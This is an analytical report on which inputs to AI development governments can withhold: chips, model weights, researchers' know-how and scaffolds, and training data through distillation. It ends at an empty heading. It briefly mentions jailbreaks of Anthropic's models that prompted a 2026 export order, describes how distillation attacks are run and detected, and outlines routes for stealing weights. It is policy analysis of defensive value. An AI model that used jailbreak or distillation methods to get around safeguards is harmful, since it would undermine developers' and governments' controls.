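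Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that both rules depended on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. A developer can also stay below a threshold without lying. It could train a very large model, never release it, and distill it into a smaller one that falls below the limit. Or it could split the training among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that a run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup>.

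### What hardware controls can do now

Ansari reviewed 20 proposals for monitoring or restricting AI hardware and rated how close each is to working, based on published research rather than tests of the hardware.

The tools for governing compute that work today are mostly administrative. Cloud companies' billing records show who used which chips and for how long. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Inspectors can visit data centers, and large ones can be detected from their electricity use. Export controls also belong in this group, but on their own they do not show where a chip goes after the sale.

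Tracking where chips go may soon be practical. A server can send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 study of how to enforce international AI agreements, proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a controlled facility. The study considers this feasible because there are so few chip factories and packaging plants. Tracing the chips that companies have already sold would be much harder.

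A tamper-proof meter inside the chip that counts operations is further away. Existing Nvidia chips have counters, but engineers built them for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the meter and another four years before enough chips have it, or roughly six to eight years in all. No prototype exists for chips that run only when several governments approve.

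The controls that a treaty between rivals would need most are therefore the least developed. Ansari thinks they may arrive too late, since they depend on a few companies continuing to make nearly all the advanced chips. Training spread over many sites also threatens these controls, because it doesn't need a big, visible cluster. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though these models are small by frontier standards.

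Chips probably don't need perfect security. A state laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, but doing that to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari suggests ensuring that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do. A back door inserted at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### The "LLM Mirage"

Controls on compute could work and still miss dangerous systems. Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the compute used to train it. Their examples are small systems that do one military job. Ukraine's military runs its small models on computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. Someone in China has compiled a set of images for training a model to recognize radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such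 a project mainly needs the right images, and another thousand chips would add almost nothing.

Gupta and Reddie also think such systems matter more in war than chatbots, because a cheap drone that finds its target can destroy a ship or tank worth far more. A government that polices only the largest training runs would miss these systems while burdening the developers of large models that nobody intends to use as weapons.

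Gupta and Reddie also make a political complaint. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a plan to ration advanced chips by country, and within four months it announced it would withdraw the plan, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200s to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could loosen the controls without showing that the harm had gone away, because they had never defined it. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but it is not evidence that withholding chips has no effect, and a government can give up a control for revenue even when its purpose is clear.

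Defenders of compute controls have a good reply, which Sastry and colleagues had made two years earlier. They pointed out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. They recommended compute controls mainly for risks from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models" and other policies for the rest. These general models can themselves be dangerous, as Mythos Preview's hacking skills show. Gupta and Reddie say they do not consider compute irrelevant.

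The disagreement over what to do is sharper. Gupta and Reddie want independent testers to measure what systems can do and adjust the thresholds to match. Testing would find dangers that a count of operations misses, but a government that finds one still needs something to withhold. Ansari warns that lowering compute limits far enough to catch miniature systems would disrupt much ordinary research and business. For a small targeting model, compute may be the wrong input to control.

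Sastry and colleagues are right if the aim is to keep a competitor from building the best general models, because a handful of companies in friendly countries make nearly all the chips those models need. But the American rules of October 2022 also aimed to slow China's military modernization. On that goal Gupta and Reddie have the better argument, because much of that modernization can run on cheap hardware.

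Gupta and Reddie are also mostly right about threshold denial. Compute controls cannot stop people from building small specialized systems or running a model that someone else has trained and released. The controls can delay a dangerous capability that so far requires a frontier training run, but only by restricting everyone able to do one, including the government's own companies.

The objection has little force against general restraint, which aims to slow general models, because those are the ones that need the compute. Such restraint is hard to verify, however. Governments that wanted to cap training runs today would have to rely on inspectors, electricity meters and cloud companies' records, and each would have to trust that its rivals had no large hidden cluster.

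## The case for model weights

A government that controls chips can stop a rival from training a model, but it has little control over a finished model that fits on a portable drive. The obvious answer is to guard the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, makes the fullest case for doing so. It argues that the weights combine nearly everything that makes a model expensive. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Without the weights, anyone who wants to reproduce such a model needs the compute, the data and the training methods.

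A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the compute to run it. RAND put the cost of that compute at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so 750,000 words would cost under $5. The architecture, which is the model's structure before training, is simple enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file. In the production function, a stolen file is close to a perfect substitute for the whole training run.

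RAND also thinks weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. Many employees need to know the architecture, and developers take much of their training data from public sources or buy it from companies that sell to others too. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file of weights, because staff and customers can use a model through a text interface that doesn't let them copy the file.

### Guarding the file

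RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading developers, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights. Most of these methods had already worked against other digital systems. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* groups them into nine categories, including running unauthorized code on the developer's machines and using stolen credentials. Spies can also recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before it reaches the developer.

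RAND then estimated which of these routes each of five kinds of attacker could carry out, and defined five corresponding security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 5 the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. Level 3 security therefore helps a good deal with threshold denial, at least for criminals, but rather little with rival denial.

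The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, and someone may notice. RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially, which would have made theft harder. Barnett puts the top open models in 2026 at about a terabyte, so growth does not seem to have helped much yet, though developers of closed models seldom publish their sizes.

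Selling access to a model makes its weights harder to secure. Customers expect the model to be online all the time, so the developer cannot keep it on machines with no network connection. In its 2024 coverage of the study, SecurityWeek noted that RAND doubted current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much developers have improved since then, because developers have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses, as RAND acknowledges. In a follow-up study of algorithmic insights, the methods behind the models, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures its lower levels require. This is a cautious guess about ordinary good practice. It is no reason to think any developer could keep out a determined intelligence service, the attacker that matters most when the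 goal is to deny rivals access.

In March 2023, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers leaked online, where anyone could download it. RAND considers this the only clear case of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, though there is arguably a second. According to Barnett, if a dangerous model reached only a limited group, the authorities might be able to intervene before it spread further, but they would have great difficulty establishing that nobody had made another copy. Tamper-proof records kept during training would not prove this either, because an attacker can sometimes recover weights from the physical behavior of the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than anyone.

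### What a thief could do with the file

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, and newer chips hold more. Ten chips per copy is a reasonable round number. Barnett's "few" chips per copy would give several times as many copies, and the few dozen that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024 would give about a third as many.

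How fast a thief can run a stolen copy also matters. Anthropic's engineers asked Mythos Preview for an attack program one evening and had it the next morning, so suppose that one agent run takes twelve hours. The last column of this table shows how long a thief would need for a thousand runs, which is about the size of the search that found the OpenBSD bug.

| Chips | Copies running at once | Time for a thousand runs |
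|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 days |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 12 hours, with room for 100 such searches at once |

These numbers are probably too low, since one loaded copy can usually handle many requests at once. But the amount of work done is still proportional to the number of chips.

For some purposes, the top row is enough. A gang that wants one working attack on one widely used program could get it from ten copies in a few weeks, or sooner with luck. Another 10,000 chips would produce the attack sooner, but the damage would depend mostly on what the gang did with it. The gang is therefore limited by access to the weights, not by inference compute. The same is true of any harm that depends on a single good answer, if the thief has the skill and equipment to act on it.

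Inference compute is the limiting input when value depends on how much work a model does. A company that wants to serve millions of customers, or a state that wants AI agents to do the work of a large research staff, gains little from a stolen model if it can run only ten copies. A chip embargo would therefore still hurt a rival that had stolen the world's best model. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could speed up progress through inference alone, which would favor whoever had the most chips.

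Theft would weaken the embargo, though. A rival that stole a model could use the chips it would have needed for training to run thousands of copies instead. It would still have to steal the next model or learn to train one.

### The June 2026 directive

Most customers never receive the weights. They send text to a model on the developer's servers and get text back, so a government can also try to control who may use the model. The United States did this with its June 12 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license for any export, re-export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world.

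*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Alan Rozenshtein called the result "a global kill switch" in Lawfare.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later, but it did little to clarify the government's aim. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to foreign nationals from everywhere. It did not explain which military uses worried it. Cyber Security News (2026) traced the order to Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers, who had raised concerns about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

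Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's position persuasive. If a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow, that it essentially meant asking the model to find flaws in some code, and that other companies' models could already do the same. If Anthropic was right, the order failed the replacement condition for a chokepoint from the start, because a foreign hacker could have switched to a competitor's model.

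Commerce lifted the controls in steps. It first let selected partners use Mythos again, including more than 100 American institutions, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. On June 30, after 18 days of controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a license for either model.

### Control of the file and control of access

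The letter raised a legal question that the withdrawal left open. American export rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Giving a foreign employee the weights probably counts as a release, but it is much less clear that answering a foreign customer's question does.

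According to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to a model does not count as releasing it under the deemed-export rule. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. It also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that customers can distill a model from its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

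That comparison is sound as law but perhaps describes the risk less well. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically. If they succeed often enough, they can acquire the capability without the weights file that the law protects.

Rozenshtein has suggested a different legal theory, under which a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled items. According to Just Security, frontier models can probably already produce technical information that the arms-export and dual-use rules cover. Commerce did not use this theory in its June letter, which named the models themselves. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23.

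However the courts rule, controlling access to a model differs in practice from controlling its weights. Tech Policy Press noted that the weights never left US territory and only access crossed borders. A company can easily withhold access as long as it alone runs the model. Anthropic cut off the whole world within hours and could restore service just as easily. It could also, in principle, watch for misuse and close individual accounts. None of this works once somebody else has the weights, so control of access depends on keeping them secure.

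Access controls also restrict only the model they apply to. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations to give defenders a head start. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the capability spread outside that group within weeks, citing comparable results that the security firms Vidoc and AISLE got from older open-weight models. Both firms are specialists, so their results are weak evidence about what an amateur could do. But the results do suggest that access controls can achieve threshold denial only if they cover every comparable model, including the free ones, which trail the closed frontier by only months.

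### Before and after publication

American export law has not restricted published weights. The Commerce Department's January 2025 plan, which also rationed chips by country, required a license to send the weights of closed models abroad if their training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not cover open-weight models, as Perkins Coie explains, and the general export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration, which was not enforcing these controls on models, had now introduced its own.

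The exemption for published weights is realistic, since a license cannot bring back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But it also rewarded publication, because the plan applied American controls to the weights of advanced models trained abroad on American-controlled hardware unless the developer published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries facing restrictions a reason to turn to open models to get around them.

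Khawam also treats publication as the dividing line. Once the weights are public, the developer has lost control of them, and export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints." Before publication, the chokepoint is the one known company that holds the file, which has a lot to lose by ignoring a government letter. Afterwards, a government has to look for businesses that people need in order to use the model at scale.

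*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling products and services around them. A government could try to disrupt those sales with sanctions, legal liability for companies that host the models, or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. Such measures could drive away a Chinese developer's customers, which may help with rival denial. They would do very little to stop a criminal gang that has already copied the weights and can run them on a dozen rented chips.

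A government that cares about threshold denial therefore has to act before publication, which in the United States raises a First Amendment question. Requiring official permission to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the late 1990s, a federal appeals court reviewing export controls on encryption software treated source code as speech in some circumstances. By extension, the argument goes, model weights are also speech, and the government may not require researchers to get a license before sharing them.

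The usual reply, made in a Lawfare article, is that people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, while nobody reads weights. Another Lawfare article adds that a limit on sharing weights would target what the file can do rather than what it expresses. That seems right for most uses of the file, though researchers do publish weights so that others can study them. The reply does not cover papers that explain how to train the model. The First Amendment clearly protects research publications, so a licensing law might keep the weights secret but still leave the training method free to spread.

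Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. In other licensing disputes, such protections have meant clear standards, quick decisions, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter would have done badly on clear standards and justification, since Commerce sent it in secret and did not explain the danger. The arrangements that followed may not be much better. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not released by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

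Safeguards of this kind slow the government down, and timing matters more than usual for weights. Nobody can reverse a mistaken approval once the weights are public, which is a strong reason to let officials delay a release while they examine the model. A judge can overturn a refusal, but the developer may have lost months by then, so developers would have an equally strong reason to insist on a deadline.

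## The case for know-how and scaffolding

A published training method does not give its readers the skill to use it. Experts often cannot say how they reach their decisions, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) explains this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Scholars call skill that is hard to put into words tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains that this knowledge belongs to particular people and that others learn it by working alongside them. Readers need some of it even to understand written instructions, so it spreads only as fast as experts have time to teach.

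People can turn part of their know-how into scaffolding. An engineer who has learned how to diagnose a failed software build can put the steps in a file, and every agent that loads the file can follow them. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes that companies turn their employees' undocumented practices into such files, known as skills. Anyone who gets the file can copy it, just as they could copy weights. A company or government has the best chance of withholding the know-how that people still carry in their heads, and AI companies pay enormous sums for it.

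### Recipes and the people who know them

Researchers who train models call this knowledge the recipe. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on China's market for AI researchers, a recipe covers model size, data mix, training route and many small tricks. Teams learn these largely by trial and error. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a new hire who already knows what fails can save an employer far more than their salary.

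Few people have had the chance to learn to train large models, because only a few companies own enough chips to practice on. One headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Mealha (2026) estimates in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that "perhaps only a few hundred" people in the world can build frontier systems at scale. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest a very small group.

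Pay also suggests that know-how is scarce. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that Meta offered AI executives as much as $300 million over four years, a claim Meta's spokesperson called false. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researcher Andrew Tulloch turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined the company a few months later. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) observed that such offers went only to the "tiny handful" who had built the largest models. Even if the true figures are much lower, they are still far above what most skilled programmers earn.

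Researchers' high pay is one sign that know-how is a binding input, but it is partly a result of having many chips. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, repeats headhunters' arithmetic that a frontier training run can cost more than $100 million and one researcher's improvements might save $10 million of that. A company that spends ten times as much on compute gains ten times as much from the same improvements. The salaries are therefore good evidence that skill and compute are complements, but they do not show that skill is the scarcer of the two for a country under a chip embargo, where the same researcher's improvements would save much less.

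### Rich companies that fell behind, and newcomers that caught up

A better test is to compare developers with similar amounts of compute. Meta is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that most of the researchers behind the original Llama had left. Meta then went on its hiring spree, but people kept leaving. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

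Meta has improved since, though it still trails. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 19 models on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Meta's best model passed 47.4% of attempts, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5%. A shortage of chips probably does not explain Meta's trouble, although Meta needs many of its chips to run its social networks and advertising.

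xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the usual example of money and chips being enough to build a leading model, but its founders also brought know-how. The founding team of about a dozen came from places such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and already knew much of how to build such models. The company built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, and its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, scored about as well as the best models of the time on many standard tests. A small experienced group was enough to reach the frontier, though perhaps not to stay there. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, xAI's Grok 4.3 passed 4.3% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21.1% with the same scaffold.

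The Chinese company DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, is stronger evidence that know-how matters. It had far fewer chips than Meta, but in January 2025 it released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was a better result than Meta got three months later. Most of the difference must have come from people and methods. But DeepSeek is also evidence against treating know-how as a chokepoint, because it recruited largely from Chinese universities, and no foreign government could withhold those people.

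Know-how also moves between companies that can already afford the chips. In the second half of 2024, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led pre-training at Alibaba for models that handle images and video as well as text. 智能涌现 credits Zhou with a quick breakthrough that became the basis of ByteDance's video model, Seedance. ByteDance has since lost people too. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left its main model team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Tencent's Hy4 passed 49.3% of attempts in Koc and colleagues' test, a little ahead of Meta's best model, though nobody outside Tencent can say how much of that is due to the new staff. Still, a company with plenty of chips seems able to make up a shortage of know-how in a year or two by recruiting, although Meta's experience shows that this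 doesn't always work.

### What a better scaffold adds

Know-how that people have written down is easier to measure, because a researcher can change the scaffold without changing the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such improvements. It reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. For each one it estimated the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

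Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original run. These gains suggest that scaffolding can substitute for training compute, but Davidson and colleagues found that they often applied to only one kind of task and that some took a lot of inference compute. One agent that gained more than tenfold on a programming test cost about 80 times as much to run, so it partly replaced training compute with inference compute. Developers have since trained many of these techniques, such as reasoning step by step, into the models themselves, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what a scaffold adds today.

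Newer studies change the scaffold and the model separately. Koc and colleagues ran nearly all of their models in five scaffolds, and *Agents' Last Exam* compared 12 models in one scaffold and up to five scaffolds with one model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used three scaffolds to test seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in a well-known set of real software bugs. They also repeated identical runs to see how much results vary by chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compiled published scores and reached the opposite conclusion from the rest.

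| Study | Testing | Effect of changing the scaffold | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 84,600 attempts at 100 tasks | 8.3 points | 47.9 points |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | mostly single runs | 4.9 to 7.2 points | 16.8 points |
| Liu and Han | 45 tasks, with repeat runs | 13% of tasks change outcome | 26% of tasks change outcome |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* | published scores | 8.5 to 13.0 points | 2.5 to 5.0 points |

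In Liu and Han's study, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold also changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, so most of the apparent effect of a new scaffold was chance. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Anthropic's commercial scaffold, Claude Code, differed from a minimal one called mini-SWE-agent by at most 2 points on average. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, similarly found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex clearly beat METR's own simple scaffolds on long tasks.

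The scaffold does make a real difference with particular models. OpenCode, a free scaffold, scored 8 to 9 points lower than its rivals with one Chinese model, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With another model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the harder tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, also found that the ranking of four scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark across 52,168 runs.

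The dissenting result has two likely explanations. One is that the gap between models looks small when the models are about equally good. Among the five best models in Koc and colleagues' study, changing the scaffold moved scores by 9.6 points and changing the model moved them by 7.9. The other is that some scaffolds are bad at a given task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a set of bugs when using a scaffold built for programming and 34% when using a general one. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% when its testers had barely connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% once they had connected it properly.

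A bad scaffold can thus waste a strong model, but going from a decent scaffold to an excellent one usually adds much less. Decent ones, such as mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, are free to download. Scaffolds differ more in how much text the model has to process. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured differences of up to 40 times per solved task. A scaffold that needs less text is therefore quite valuable to somebody with few chips.

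Stanislav Fort's claim that the moat is the system and not the model therefore looks too strong as a general rule. These studies mostly cover programming and everyday tasks, and a specialized system for finding security flaws could contain more knowledge that outsiders lack. But a system is a moat only if it is hard to copy. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a few common components, such as file-editing tools and helper agents for testing, to mini-SWE-agent. On tasks that involve writing whole programs, their version recovered about four-fifths of Claude Code's advantage over the minimal scaffold.

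### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

When the task stays the same, a scaffold's advantage generally shrinks as models improve. Hu and colleagues collected public scores in which a full-featured scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 points with the next version of that model. In their own tests on 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest.

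The pattern reversed when the job was to write a whole program from scratch. Weaker models gained nothing consistent from the complex scaffold, while the strongest gained 7 to 9 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds and five models on questions that require browsing the web and reading files, with up to three attempts at each. Starace had publicly predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the prediction failed in 5,907 runs. At the harder level, the scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's most capable model by up to 28 points, more than for its smaller models. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software error and falls to 14 if they count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

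In Koc and colleagues' data, the effect does not fade at the frontier either. GPT-6 Astra passed between 55% and 65% of attempts, depending on the scaffold. All five OpenAI models did worst in Claude Code, a competitor's product, which suggests that the fit between model and scaffold matters more than how elaborate the scaffold is.

Stronger models probably stop needing scaffolding for old tasks but still need it for harder ones. For threshold denial, the old tasks matter because the dangerous capability is fixed. The scaffold used to find the OpenBSD bug was already simple, and a group that needed a skilled engineer to build an agent last year may manage this year with a free scaffold and a better model.

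### Withholding skill

Nobody can withhold a scaffold that is free to download, and a company that keeps its own scaffold secret delays competitors only until they build something similar. Controls on know-how therefore have to apply to people and what they publish.

Trade-secret law lets an American company sue a former employee who takes documents or passes on a specific secret method. It does not stop that person from using general skill, or stop a rival from working out the method independently. Violations are also hard to detect. A new employee who says "don't bother trying that" leaves no evidence in the finished model, and 智能涌现 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods during job interviews. A lawsuit may punish a competitor in the same country, but it would do little against a foreign government.

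Non-compete agreements would do more, since they keep people from changing jobs at all. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voids most of them, and Chinese law limits them to two years. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) describes how quickly people can move as a result. Lilian Weng announced on July 27, 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and two days later the press reported that she had joined OpenAI.

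Competition regulators may make some of these moves harder. According to 钟 (2026, *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*), the US Federal Trade Commission said in 2025 that deals to acquire another company's staff could be unfair competition. The Justice Department then investigated an arrangement between Google and the start-up Character.AI. Blocking such deals would protect smaller American companies but would do almost nothing to keep skill from a foreign rival.

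Governments can also restrict people by nationality. The US rules of October 2022 required Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. This was practical because the factories were few and well known, but a researcher who knows how to train models can work almost anywhere. Many researchers in American laboratories are Chinese, and 钟 reports that more of them are already going home. Shutting them out would deprive American companies of their skill and probably deliver it to China.

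Developers can keep their methods secret, as OpenAI did in March 2023 when its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. This secrecy mostly affects universities and small companies, which cannot hire people who know the methods or pay for the experiments to rediscover them. It delays well-funded competitors less. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training, and DeepSeek published a method with similar results four months later.

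Restrictions on research matter most for general restraint. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a training run one-tenth the size would be enough to reach the same capability after about two years, and at the high end after less than seven months. A cap on training runs would soon be useless unless governments also slowed the research. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. This would fail if they moved to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that will not open its military data centers is unlikely to open a secret research program. Companies also continue to publish work on training across scattered clusters, which would make a cap harder to enforce.

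### If AI systems supply the skill

All these controls assume that the skill belongs to people. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Part of that change is visible in scaffolding. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), an automatically optimized scaffold raised one DeepSeek model's score on a set of tasks from 33 to 58. Tacit knowledge is also becoming easier to extract, because a language model can study experts' decisions and write down the rules they seem to have followed. Manual skills, which matter more in making weapons or growing pathogens, are harder to transfer this way.

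Once a model has a research skill, its owner can run as many copies as they have chips for. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips ran about a thousand copies, each able to do the work of one person who can lead a large training run. That would be five times the number of such people the headhunter counted in all of China. The copies would share the same blind spots and compete for compute to run their experiments, so the gain would be less than fivefold. But a shortage of skilled people would no longer hold back anyone who had the model and the chips.

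Know-how would then be as easy or hard to withhold as the weights of the models that have it. For now, weak models are poor substitutes for experts. In *Harness-Zero*, when the weakest of four models reviewed and corrected the steps of another copy of itself, it replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed and made the results worse. A developer that kept its strongest model private would therefore also withhold research skill, until someone published a model nearly as good.

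## The case for data and model outputs

A developer that sells access to a model passes on a little of the model's skill with every answer, because others can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. This became a serious dispute between the United States and China in 2026. Model outputs are only one kind of data, though, and some kinds are much easier to withhold than others.

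### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Scarce for a large developer? | Easy to copy? | Can anyone withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Licensed or private records | Sometimes | Yes, once they leave the owner | Yes, the owner can |
| Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning | Good ones are | Yes, they are software | Sellers can refuse, but buyers can write their own |
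| Outputs of stronger models | Yes | Yes | Partly, by closing accounts |

A hospital can refuse to share its records, but every large country has hospitals of its own. Much commercial data also has equivalents in other countries. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* rates the device data of the Chinese company Xiaomi and the video data of ByteDance at least as highly as the data Apple and Google hold.

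In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project with tests that show whether the model fixed a bug. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists purchased environments among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, alongside smuggled chips and distillation. A government could require licenses for those sales, but a skilled team can write environments itself or have a strong model write them.

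### How distillation works

In the original technique, from 2015, a small "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to every possible answer. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, so developers now train on the teacher's finished text instead:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skill it wants, often about a million of them. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today* that this is often the hardest part.
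2. It sends the prompts to the teacher through an API, the interface that lets programs query a model, and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are worth the most.
3. It checks the answers and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer one token at a time, which moves the student's weights towards what the teacher would write.
5. It improves the student with reinforcement learning, using the student's own attempts.

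In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on a small set of 10,750 examples. They made the set by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and having another OpenAI model translate them. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

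Providers have trouble stopping distillation because a distiller and an ordinary customer can send the same prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which is harmless on its own and suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

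Distillation also weakens a chip embargo. The teacher model runs on American chips, so the student's developer in effect uses American compute. Anthropic, which supports export controls, replies that distillers also need advanced chips, and this is true of the last two steps.

### The allegations and the crackdown

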